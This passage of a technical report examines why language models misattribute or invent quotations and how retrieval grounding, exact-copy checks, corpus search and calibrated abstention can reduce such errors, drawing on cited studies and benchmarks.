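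Errors arise when the name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave a famous paper that he didn't write. In another experiment, they artificially activated the familiar-name signals for a made-up person, Michael Batkin, and the model answered that he played chess.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found something similar in Google's Gemma models. They identified internal patterns that distinguish known from unknown athletes, films, cities and songs. Strengthening the "known" pattern led a model to invent facts about unknown names, while strengthening the "unknown" pattern made it refuse to answer questions about famous ones.

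Zhong and colleagues found a related signal for academic papers in Qwen3-32B. Using the model's internal state just before it began its answer, they could predict 61.5% of the variation in the logarithm of papers' citation counts, compared with about 13% using the title alone. Suppressing the signal caused more errors on papers whose authors the model normally got right, and it increased errors more than random changes of the same size did.

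The researchers changed internal signals of familiarity and the answers changed, which is direct evidence that these signals affect answers but only indirect evidence about quotations. A tester could look for the same effect by asking for quotations from famous people with many recorded remarks, famous people with few, and people the model is unlikely to know. If familiarity stops the model from declining to answer, it should fabricate most often for famous people with few recorded remarks.

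Detecting such errors from a model's internal states may take more than one classifier. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Qwen2.5-32B's internal states to spot errors in the references it generated. Each worked well on the part of the reference it was trained on, but a classifier trained on titles, for example, was close to chance on authors. Errors in a quotation's wording and errors in the speaker's name may likewise appear differently in the internal states.

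### Invented quotations that come back as sources

In July 2025, Donald Trump shared an AI-generated video of Barack Obama's arrest. India's *Economic Times* published a story that quoted the disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz as calling the video "political disinformation at its worst". *Why this Indian newsroom AI story scandal should terrify readers* (Dawes, 2025) reports that Jankowicz wrote on Bluesky a day later that she had never spoken to the newspaper. She watched the invented words spread to the news portal MSN and from there into chatbots' answers. The newspaper later removed the quotation but added no correction.

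At a conference in Hamburg that September, Jankowicz said that the quotation was made up in an AI-generated article and that other AI tools then picked it up, according to the live notes in NEXT's *Nina Jankowicz* (2025). Dawes also considers the quotation "almost certainly" a hallucination.

Neither account specifies whether the chatbots found the words by searching the web or learned them in training. Search is much more likely, because Dawes's article appeared on 8 August, at most about three weeks after the original story, and developers usually need longer than that to train and release a model on new text. Search can spread an invention this quickly. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) describes a test in which a BBC journalist published made-up facts on a blog, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated them.

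The Jankowicz case is therefore direct evidence that chatbots can repeat a published fabrication, but it doesn't show that training caused them to do so. Copies of the fabrication could still enter later models' training data, and each copy would make the false attribution more frequent. EFF found that a journalist at the website WinBuzzer had used a fake quotation attributed to EFF staff member Corynne McSherry in one story and then repeated it in two more. Reputable outlets can spread fabrications too. In *Digital Doppelgangers*, the American news programme Democracy Now! corrected a quotation attributed to the author Naomi Klein, which it had broadcast before discovering that AI had generated it.

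Some publishers may be trying to influence models. In the same Hamburg talk, Jankowicz described the Pravda network, a group of 97 low-quality websites that publish more than 3 million articles a year. She believes they are meant for machines to read.

A tester could check whether a model learned the Jankowicz quotation in training by turning off search and asking two models who said it, one with training data that ends before July 2025 and one with later data. A model might guess Jankowicz from the subject alone, so the test should include similar invented lines that have never been online. Training is the likely cause if only the newer model names her more often for the published line than for the unpublished ones.

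### Searching a training corpus

Developers of some open models publish their training data, so anyone can look up what the models trained on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an answer from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models with the models' entire training data, which is 3.2 billion documents for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct.

OLMoTrace uses a search engine called infini-gram, which in effect sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. All the places where "very dumb thing" begins are then next to each other in the sorted list. Infini-gram counts how many times the phrase appears by finding the two ends of that block and calculating its length.

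OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the corpus. It keeps the most distinctive ones, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. This helps find a possible source, but the limit of ten makes the tool unsuitable for counting matching documents. It also ends each match at a full stop, so it splits a two-sentence quotation.

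*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an example in which an answer about the singer Celine Dion breaks into several pieces that each appear in the training corpus, such as "Her career took off when she won the 1988". A false sentence could also consist of such pieces, so a match doesn't show that an answer is true. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document is not necessarily the cause of the answer.

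To test quotations, a researcher could combine these searches with a memory test:

1. Choose an open model and an index of its own training data.
2. Choose quotations with good evidence of the true speaker. Include some that websites credit to someone more famous, and some genuine lines by the same famous people.
3. Use infini-gram to count a distinctive run of words from each quotation, including variants in punctuation, capitals and wording.
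4. Read a random sample of the matching documents, and note whom each one credits.
5. With search off, ask the model 20 times who said each line, and record the names it gives.
6. Compare the credits in the corpus with the model's answers.

Someone has to read the documents because pages that correct a misattribution also contain the famous name. Suppose 100 documents contain the Lorraine joke and Churchill's name, but 40 of them explain that Spears said it and the other 60 credit Churchill. Another five credit Spears without mentioning Churchill. Churchill leads 100 to 45 if we count names, but only 60 to 45 if we count attributions.

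The analysis also has to separate the effect of these credits from the pull of a famous name. For each quotation with a famous wrong speaker, the researcher can fit:

ln(answers naming the famous speaker / answers naming the true one) = a + b × ln(credits to the famous speaker / credits to the true one) + c × ln(mentions of the famous speaker / mentions of the true one)

"Mentions" are all appearances of a person's name in the corpus. Adding 0.5 to every count avoids dividing by zero. If b is clearly positive, the model's answers follow the credits in its training data, as the aggregator explanation predicts. If only c is positive, the model is probably guessing the better-known name. The two ratios often rise together, so the sample needs some quotations where they differ, such as lines that most documents correctly credit to the less famous person.

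Exact searches miss altered wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this problem in computer code. After variables and other identifiers were renamed, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match. Searching for several short fragments of a quotation reduces this problem but produces more false matches.

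No published study seems to have compared a model's answers about quotations with how often each quotation appears with each speaker in its training data. Berman and colleagues counted Google results for authors' names to match demographic groups for fame, but those counts don't show how often a corpus credits a quotation to each possible speaker. Zhong and colleagues used infini-gram to count the documents in two open corpora that contained both the title and the first author of each of 6,048 papers. Papers with more citations tended to have higher counts, but the counts varied greatly with capitalization and punctuation. The developers of the three models in the main test haven't disclosed their training data, and Zhong and colleagues left directly comparing corpus counts with errors to future work.

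Even a strong correlation would not rule out other causes. A researcher could get direct evidence by inventing speakers and remarks, then training copies of a small model on text that credits each remark to the wrong speaker in 10%, 50% or 90% of cases. If wrong answers increase with the share of false credits, repetition of those credits is the cause, at least in that model. Using invented speakers also avoids creating new false quotations attributed to real people.

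## Making a model quote from a retrieved source

*Retrieval grounding* requires a model to base its answer on documents found by search, not on its memory. This makes attribution much easier. On ATTRIBENCH, models named almost every author correctly once the prompt included the name. But news assistants that search the web still misquote their sources because, even with the source in its prompt, a model normally generates the quotation token by token and can change the wording. It is safer to have the model select the passage and an ordinary program copy it from the source.

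### The pipeline

1. Turn the request into a search. Pick out the speaker, subject, occasion and likely dates, and add words the speaker may have used. Someone who asks about a "trade war" may want a sentence that mentions only tariffs.
2. Rank the documents by how close they are to the original speech. Recordings and full transcripts come first, then texts the speaker published, news reports from the time, and later books and articles. Quote aggregators serve only as leads.
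3. Select a passage that includes the sentences before and after the likely quotation.
4. Have the model return the position of the words, such as their sentence numbers, and let the program copy them.
5. Attach the speaker, date and link from the stored record, not from the model's answer.
6. Have the program compare every quotation in the finished answer with the stored text.
7. If the check fails, remove the quotation marks or the whole sentence.

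If the search misses the right document, the later steps can't recover the quotation. To test medical answers, Zhang and colleagues wrote 222 questions, each based on a known section of a clinical guideline. A keyword search had that section among its top five results for 72.5% of the questions, and a search by meaning did for 79.7%. Claude Sonnet 5, choosing from short summaries of the sections, found it for 93.2% while returning only about four sections. Some of the misses were probably harmless, because another section may have contained the same information, but a quotation from a particular speech is less likely to have a substitute.

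*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models reliably identified relevant documents but struggled to locate the exact evidence in them. In one comparison, the model Qwen had an F1 score of 58 out of 100 for documents and 6 for passages. A different setup raised the passage score to 24 but lowered the document score to 49.

A model should search for a source before it writes a quotation. Schreieder and colleagues found that 58% of the methods that use outside sources retrieve them first, while 18% generate an answer and then look for evidence. Generating first is risky with quotations because the model may already have invented the words, and a search will often find something similar enough to look like support.

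The final check can be short:

The final check takes a quote, the speaker it is attributed to, the source document, and the start and end positions of the matching passage. It reports a wording error if either position falls inside a word, or if the quote and the passage still differ after both are tidied. If the wording is right, it reports a speaker error when anyone other than the named speaker is talking in the passage, and otherwise passes the quote.

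result = final_check(quote, speaker, document, start, end)
if result == "pass":
    print document.text[start:end] in quotation marks,
        with the speaker, date and link
else if result == "wording" and the passage supports a paraphrase:
    print the paraphrase without quotation marks
else:
    delete the sentence
```

Here `tidy` standardizes spacing and the style of dashes and quotation marks, but it must not delete words or apostrophes. The word-boundary rule stops "legal" from matching part of "illegal". There is no similarity cutoff, since a cutoff could accept a quotation with a missing "not". The program also has to look for quotation marks elsewhere in the answer and fail any quotation without a position in a document.

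Removing the quotation marks helps only if the sentence is accurate as a paraphrase. It doesn't correct a misattribution, so the program deletes any sentence that names the wrong speaker.

### A remark in Congress

*TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) prints a passage from a speech by a member of Congress about the families of police officers who died after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. It also prints GPT-5's attempt to return the last three sentences of that passage.

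The search combines the member's name with words such as "officers", "families" and "Capitol". It might find a video, the Congressional Record, a press release and some news stories. The program ranks the video and the Record first, then splits the relevant passage into seven numbered sentences.

GPT-5 should have returned sentences 5, 6 and 7 of the speech. Instead, it returned sentences 3, 4 and 7, all genuine, as one continuous quotation. In the speech, sentence 7, "That is not happening, and that is a shame," follows a request for "a small gesture, a plaque". In GPT-5's version, it follows sentence 4, which says the families want recognition from the people the officers rescued, so the complaint seems to be about recognition in general.

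A program that checked each sentence separately would pass all three. The final check rejects the joined version because it isn't a continuous passage in the document. If the model returned sentence numbers instead of text, the program could detect the gap between sentences 4 and 7 immediately. The model could then choose sentences 6 and 7, or the answer could say, without quotation marks, that the member thought it was a shame there was no plaque. The program would take the member's name, the date and the link from the Record.

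Members can insert text into the Record that nobody spoke, so the system should also find the words in the video. An exact search may fail because the Record is edited and speech recognition makes its own changes. McCammon gives examples such as "Rule XX" becoming "Rule 20". The system therefore needs a loose search to find the right moment and a strict comparison to decide what to print.

McCammon tested how well six models could find the start and end times of quotations in a congressional transcript of 2,772 sentences. The quotations' wording differed slightly from the transcript's. Using a text-matching program to select a short extract for the model to search raised accuracy by 4 to 50 percentage points. It also cut the average time from 16.1 to 8.1 seconds and the cost of each correct answer from about 5.5 cents to less than half a cent.

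If the video's wording differs from the Record's, the answer should quote the video. If the wording is unclear, the answer can quote the Record and name it as the source.

### Asking for known wording

Some methods try to improve quotations without any documents. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to ordinary questions. They then measured how much of each answer appeared word for word in Wikipedia, using a measure called the QUIP-Score:

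QUIP-Score = 25-character sequences in the answer that also appear in Wikipedia / all 25-character sequences in the answer

On a set of real search questions, the best prompt told ChatGPT to use only information "that can be attributed to Wikipedia", which raised its overlap score from 32.8% to 37.0%. Two prompts that asked for direct quotes scored lower, at 33.8% and 32.9%. Across models and sets of questions, the best prompt increased the overlap by 5% to 105% compared with no added prompt.

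Random documents from a general collection scored about 17%, so these scores don't mean that a third of the text consisted of quotations. But answers with higher overlap contained hallucinations less often. In samples of 50 answers, 20% of those in the lowest quarter of the scale contained hallucinations, compared with 6% in the highest.

The method has a weakness when used for quotations, because a model can surround an invented line with familiar text. When asked to complete the slogan of Smokey Bear, the mascot of a campaign against forest fires, one model answered "Only you can remember". Mentioning Wikipedia in the prompt increased the overlap in the model's explanation but did not correct the slogan.

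*Quote-Tuning* trains the model to have the same preference. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) generated several answers to each question, paired answers of similar length where one had a much higher QUIP-Score, and trained the model to prefer that one. On the search questions, this raised Llama 2's score from 34.9% to 54.5%, while the Wikipedia prompt alone raised it only to 36.2%. Generating 32 answers and keeping the one with the most overlap raised the score to 50.4%, but took far more computing.

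The largest gain from Quote-Tuning in any experiment was 130%. However, the training rewards any matching text, not just remarks by named people. A high score can come from fragments of many pages, and the answer doesn't show which page each fragment came from or who said it. Both methods may be useful when no documents are available, but neither can verify a quotation.

### Making the copy exact

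DeepMind's GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters, was an early system that guaranteed exact copying. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes training it to give an answer, the title of a web page and a supporting quotation from that page. Once special symbols marked the start of the quotation, the software let the model generate only text that matched a retrieved document. If the document said "a very dumb thing", the model could not continue "a very" with "stupid".

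Without this restriction, about 75% of the quotations were verbatim after the first stage of training. The restriction, not the training, supplied the guarantee.

Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. GopherCite met both standards on 80% of factual search questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. When it declined to answer just under a third of the questions, the rates among the answers it gave rose to 90% and 80%. These figures measure the quality of the answers, not the accuracy of quotations from public figures.

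Newer systems can avoid having the model write the quotation. *SPIRE* (2026) labels each sentence, list item or paragraph, and the model returns only the labels. The program uses them to find the original text, so the model cannot paraphrase it. The developer Simon Willison describes a similar approach called Deterministic Quoting, which Matt Yeung proposed.

Some companies now offer developers a service that makes a model quote from a retrieved source. Anthropic's *Citations* describes an interface that splits plain text and PDFs into sentences. Claude's answer includes the cited text and its position, by character number in plain text and page number in PDFs. Anthropic guarantees that these positions are valid, but this does not guarantee that the whole answer is correct.

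The developer still has to make the program print the cited text inside the quotation marks, because the model's answer is separate from the source text and can differ from it. In Anthropic's example the difference is trivial. Claude writes "the grass is green" while the cited text is "The grass is green." The program should also reject a quotation that comes without a citation, since a prompt that demands only JSON, a common data format, may produce few citations or none.

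For transcripts, developers can supply their own blocks of text instead of using automatic sentence breaks. One block per speech turn would let a program look up the speaker from the block number. Smaller blocks would allow shorter quotations but make it easier to omit context.

In Google's example of its web search interface, start and end positions mark a section of the model's answer, and a separate list gives the web pages that support it. This helps a reader find the source, but a program still has to open the page and look for the quoted words.

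### How well current models copy text

Zhang and colleagues' medical test shows how well models copy when they are instructed to quote exactly but nothing forces them to. The table gives results from the first of three runs for seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Quotations that match exactly | Match after allowing for formatting and ellipses | Claims fully supported by matching quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
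| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 88.5% | 94.5% | 60.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 61.7% | 78.8% | 21.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.8% | 66.2% | 13.2% |

The best models copied almost perfectly, so the choice of model matters a lot if a system has no other safeguard. But the test was fairly easy, because the guidelines were clean text and every question had an answer in them. Transcripts with interruptions and several speakers would probably cause more errors.

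Withholding the source doesn't necessarily stop a model from quoting. In *GRACE* (2026), two small models answered questions about Canadian law with and without the text of the statute. Without it, both produced substantially more quotations that the researchers couldn't trace to the law. Qwen3-4B also quoted more often without the statute, with 0.9 quotations per answer compared with 0.3. A quotation system should therefore not print quotation marks when the search finds nothing.

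Very long documents cause further problems. Senator Cory Booker's 25-hour speech in 2025 came to more than 640,000 tokens. McCammon found that Gemini 2.5 Flash located exact quotations with about 87% accuracy in transcripts of 500,000 tokens and 84% in transcripts of 900,000. When the quotations' wording was slightly altered, accuracy at 900,000 tokens was 69%. McCammon recommends ordinary text search without a model when the exact wording is known.

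When a quotation was absent from the transcript, as an invented one may be, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly reported it missing 95% to 100% of the time. Even a 5% failure rate would link some false quotations to a real moment in a speech, though the final comparison should catch most of these false matches.

Summaries can help a system find a speech, as they did in the medical test, but the program has to copy quotations from the full text because summaries don't preserve exact wording. Storing summaries instead of full text can also make ordinary answers less accurate. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) deleted random tokens from stored conversations and asked GPT-4o-mini questions about them. Accuracy fell from 43.5% with the full text to 8.4% with a fifth of it.

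Exact quotations also don't make the rest of an answer reliable. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested tools that answer questions from a supplied set of documents. Google's NotebookLM, which cites passages in its answers, had hallucinations in 2 of 15 answers, ChatGPT in 6 of 15, and Gemini in 4 of 10. The samples are too small to rank the tools with confidence, and the errors included more than misquotations.

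### Errors that pass an exact match

A model that copies a source exactly also copies its errors. If a web page credits Churchill with the Cross of Lorraine joke, a quotation copied from it will pass the wording check, and so will the speaker label. QUILL's perfect authenticity score has the same weakness. Menick and colleagues did not filter out unreliable web pages, and they warn that even a good source can mislead. When they asked GopherCite what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and correctly quoted the company's slogan. On questions from *TruthfulQA*, raters judged 59% of one version's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% truthful and informative.

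A system that quotes from retrieved sources should rank primary records above other sources and require two independent sources when no primary record is available. Two newspapers that printed the same agency report count as one source. If the only evidence is a news story from the time, the answer should name it so the reader knows whose version of the quotation it is.

A genuine quotation can also mislead when it is cut short. If a minister says, "I would resign if I had misled this House, but I have not," the words "I would resign" match the record exactly but misrepresent what the minister said. Copying whole sentences by default prevents this error, but a whole sentence can still mislead if, for example, a politician reads out an opponent's claim and rejects it in the next sentence. A person or a second model should read the neighbouring sentences and decide whether the quotation keeps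 its meaning.

GopherCite generates the answer first and then a quotation to support it, which could favour a convenient fragment. A quotation system can instead select the passage first and then write the introduction to it. As a further safeguard, Menick and colleagues suggest having another model look for quotations that count against the answer.

The sentence around a quotation also needs to be checked. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations in the medical test matched the guidelines, but most of its claims contained something that the quotations didn't support. In one case, it wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation recommended aspirin without giving a starting date. An answer could likewise say that a minister promised a tax cut next year but quote only "we will cut taxes".

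This problem can often be fixed. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the sections that Claude Opus 5 had already read, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most models also improved when told to support every point of a sentence. If a system can't find support for a detail, it should remove that detail.

When a source contains dialogue, a model can quote words that appear in it but credit the wrong speaker, as when ChatGPT attributed Svyrydenko's "balanced and fair" to Zelensky. The program should store transcripts as separate turns, take the speaker's name from the turn that contains the words, and reject any quotation that runs across two speakers. It also needs to detect when one speaker is quoting another.

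Translations, such as the interpreter's English in Trudeau's address on the tariffs, can pass the check because the program compares the English answer with an English page. The answer should either give the original words or label the English as a translation and say who made it. A model's own translation should appear without quotation marks unless it is clearly labeled.

An invented quotation can also exactly match text on a machine-written page. The invented Jankowicz quotation spread from the *Economic Times* to MSN, so a system that simply counted sources would have found two. When a page's origin is uncertain, the system should trace the earliest copy and look for a recording, the speaker's own published text or a reporter who heard the words. If it finds none of these, it should leave the quotation out.

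### The cost of checking

The final comparison takes almost no time, but searching, reading the context and finding a second source take longer. Even McCammon's faster method took about eight seconds on average to find one quotation in one transcript. A company can reduce the delay by preparing transcripts of major speeches in advance, though breaking news will still need a live search.

Strict rules also mean more abstentions. Suppose the available records contain 80% of the remarks that users ask for, the search finds the right document for 93% of those, and 97% of the selected quotations pass the final check. The share of requests that end with a quotation is:

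0.80 × 0.93 × 0.97 ≈ 72%

The other 28% get a paraphrase or no quotation. Adding records would help most in this example, because missing records account for 20 of those 28 percentage points. Loosening the final check would recover only about two points, and some of the recovered quotations would be false.

Anthropic's interface can't cite a scanned PDF unless it contains extractable text. Text recognition can supply that text, but it may introduce errors, which the interface would then copy into the answer. A person should compare important quotations with the image of the page.

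Publishers may also refuse access. Many news sites have paywalls or block AI crawlers, and a company that wants to store full articles for checking may need a licence. Parliamentary records are generally easier to obtain. A system that relies on free sources could therefore quote legislators well but find few quotations from a scientist whose remarks appeared only in subscription magazines.

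## Making a model say when it is unsure

A model sometimes finds no usable source for a requested quotation, and it never has one when working from memory. Declining all such requests would be safe but unhelpful. A better answer shows how doubtful the quotation is and which part is in doubt.

### Two doubts in one quotation

A quotation carries two uncertainties: whether the words are genuine, and whether the named person said them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone said exactly these words and, if someone did, a 70% chance that it was the person named. The chance that the whole claim is right is:

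P(words genuine) × P(right speaker, if the words are genuine) = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

The remaining 37% consists of a 27% chance that the words are genuine but the speaker is wrong, and a 10% chance that the words are not genuine. The probability that the speaker is right has to assume that the words are genuine. If we just ask a model how likely it is that Churchill said a line, its answer may already include doubt about the words, and multiplying it by the probability that the words are genuine would count that doubt twice.

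Swapping the two figures gives the same 63% but calls for a different answer, so a single percentage is not enough.

| Words genuine | Right speaker, if genuine | Whole claim | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Churchill said, followed by the quotation |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 | The line is widely credited to Churchill, but I cannot find a source showing that he said it |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | Churchill seems to have made this point, but I am not sure of the words (no quotation marks) |
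| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | I cannot find a source for this line |

Phrases like these are usually better than percentages. Kalai and colleagues point out that stating probabilities can produce unnatural sentences, such as a claim to be "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. But the phrases are also factual claims. "Widely credited to" is true only if many sources do credit the person. "I cannot find a source" is true only if the model searched, and if it didn't, "I don't remember a source" is more accurate.

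Testers should record hedged answers in a separate column. Otherwise a model could put "reportedly" before every quotation and never be marked wrong.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. To check a model in the same way, a tester groups its quotations by stated confidence and compares each group with the reference record. Here is a constructed example with 100 quotations:

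| Stated confidence | Quotations | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 20 points |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 points |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0 points |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12

The *Brier score* is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct quotation and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better. An incorrect quotation given with 95% confidence adds 0.9025 to the total before averaging, while a correct one adds 0.0025. The Brier score for the whole table is 0.233.

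Testers should report both calibration error and Brier score, because the two can give conflicting results. The model in the table is right 60% of the time. If it stated 60% confidence for every quotation, its calibration error would fall to zero, but its confidence would no longer help distinguish correct quotations from incorrect ones, and its Brier score would worsen slightly, to 0.240.

Small groups also make the gaps unreliable. With 30 right out of 40, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 60% to 86%, so the model is clearly overconfident when it states 95%. With 24 right out of 40, the interval runs from about 45% to 74%, so the ten-point gap could be due to chance.

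A model can have a low calibration error and still fabricate often. Kalai's team explains why in a 2026 follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, while one that is always right and always states 0% has the highest possible error.

### Getting a confidence figure

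The simplest method is to ask the model for two percentages, the chance that the words are genuine and the chance that the speaker is correct if they are. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the percentages as text, and they may have little to do with its accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions on general subjects, most models had calibration errors above 70% in mid-2025.

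Training can improve the percentages. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes rewarding a model for both right answers and calibrated confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for such a reward, where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = y − (p − y)²

A right name scores 0.99 at 90% confidence. A wrong name scores −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.04 at 20%. An answer with a probability q of being right scores q² on average if the model states q as its confidence, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer. This addresses the worry that a model might learn to give answers that are certainly wrong, with 0% confidence, since these are perfectly calibrated but score 0.

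*Token probabilities* are better suited to checking exact wording because they show where the model could easily have produced a different word. If "dumb" had a probability of 30% and "stupid" had 20%, the adjective needs checking even if every other word was nearly certain. The product of all the probabilities is a poor guide because it falls with length. Ten tokens at 98% each multiply to 82%, and thirty multiply to 55%. The lowest single probability avoids this problem, but it still measures only how predictable the words are, so a cliché can score high even if the politician never said it.

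Token probabilities can also indicate how unsure a model is about the speaker, but the program has to add up the probabilities of different forms of the same name, such as "Disraeli" and "Lord Beaconsfield". Some commercial services don't provide these probabilities.

*Agreement across repeated samples* needs no such access. The tester asks the same question ten times in separate conversations and counts how often the answers agree. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that when a model lacks the knowledge to answer, its answers tend to be arbitrary and to contradict one another. The method works for checking who said a quotation, since there is usually one right name. For checking the wording, the prompt has to ask for a particular sentence from a particular speech, since ten different answers to "Quote Einstein" could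 all be genuine, and the program has to compare the exact words.

*Semantic entropy* groups the repeated answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose seven of ten answers name Churchill, in various forms, two name de Gaulle and one names Spears. The entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if they all differed. Grouping by meaning helps with names but is unsuitable for exact wording, because it puts "dumb" and "stupid" in the same group.

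A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether an answer is right. It requires access to the model's internals and a set of quotations that people have checked. A quotation's wording and its speaker probably need separate probes, as the parts of an academic reference did.

A model can also check its own sentences in a second step. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) tested this by having models change one key phrase in true sentences to make them false, then asking the same models to spot the false ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step. It also wrongly flagged about 11% of the true sentences. For facts about people, it caught fewer than 40% of the false ones even with reasoning. These are old models and the sentences were not quotations, but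 swapping a speaker's name is a similar change.

No published study seems to have compared all these methods on quotations. A sensible first test would use the lowest token probability to measure the model's confidence in the wording, and agreement across ten samples to measure its confidence in the speaker.

### Confident agreement on the wrong speaker

All of these methods measure how strongly the model favours an answer, which depends on its training text as well as on the truth. Spears made the Cross of Lorraine joke, but if 95% of the credits for it go to Churchill, a model that has learned those frequencies will name Churchill 95% of the time. The chance that ten out of ten answers name him is then about 60%, or about 86% at a temperature of 0.7. When all ten do, the semantic entropy is zero and the probability of Churchill's name is high, even though the answer is wrong.

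When a model has learned a misattribution that its training text repeats, its confidence matches that text but not the reference record. Disagreement between a model's sampled answers is therefore good evidence that it doesn't know the speaker, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it does. This is less of a problem for remarks that appear only once in training, because the model hasn't seen the same error repeated.

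A tester can expose confident mistakes on contested sayings by measuring calibration for those sayings separately, since a few dozen such mistakes will barely change an average that includes hundreds of ordinary quotations. In a product, a high confidence score should not replace a primary source for a line that appears on quote aggregator sites. Asking the model who else has been credited with the line may also help, since pages that correct a misattribution usually name both people.

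### Why grading rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a major reason hallucinations survive post-training, because developers select and adjust models to score well on such tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an abstention could score lower than a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

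*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

In the first test, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told always to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first test was therefore due to abstaining rather than to less knowledge.

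Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is zero when p equals t, so answering pays only above the threshold. At t = 0.8, the penalty is 0.8/0.2, or 4 points:

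- At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.0, so the model should abstain.
- At 90% confidence, it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5, so the model should answer.

(For t = 0.75, the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, which is also the figure in the *Nature* follow-up.)

The rule can apply to each part of a quotation separately. If there is a 90% chance that the words are genuine and a 63% chance that both the words and the speaker are right, asserting both has an expected score of 0.63 − 0.37 × 4 = −0.85. Asserting only that the words are genuine has an expected score of +0.5. At this threshold, the model should give the words and say that the speaker is unconfirmed.

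The rule can fail when a model is poorly calibrated. At t = 0.8, the model in the constructed example would answer only the 40 quotations it rated at 95%. It would earn 30 points for its 30 correct answers and lose 40 for its 10 wrong ones, which is worse than abstaining on everything.

Stating the threshold matters because a model has no other way to determine how serious an error is. But ordinary users almost never state one, so a tester should also run the questions without it to measure the model's default behavior.

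### How often current models abstain

Most evidence on abstention is about facts in general rather than quotations. The *Nature* experiment tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA in February 2026. All four abstained more when the question stated a higher threshold. With a stated penalty of 1 point per error, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

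In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models 6,000 expert questions in fields such as law, health and software, and told them to answer only if they were confident. The benchmark's main index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

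Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get fully right, including those it declined, rather than among the questions it attempted. GPT-5 had a rate of 81% and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 26%, but both gave roughly 1.3 or 1.4 wrong answers for every right one. GPT-5 got 39% of all questions right and about 49% wrong, while Haiku got 16% right and about 22% wrong. Haiku made fewer errors in total because it answered less often, not because its answers were more trustworthy.

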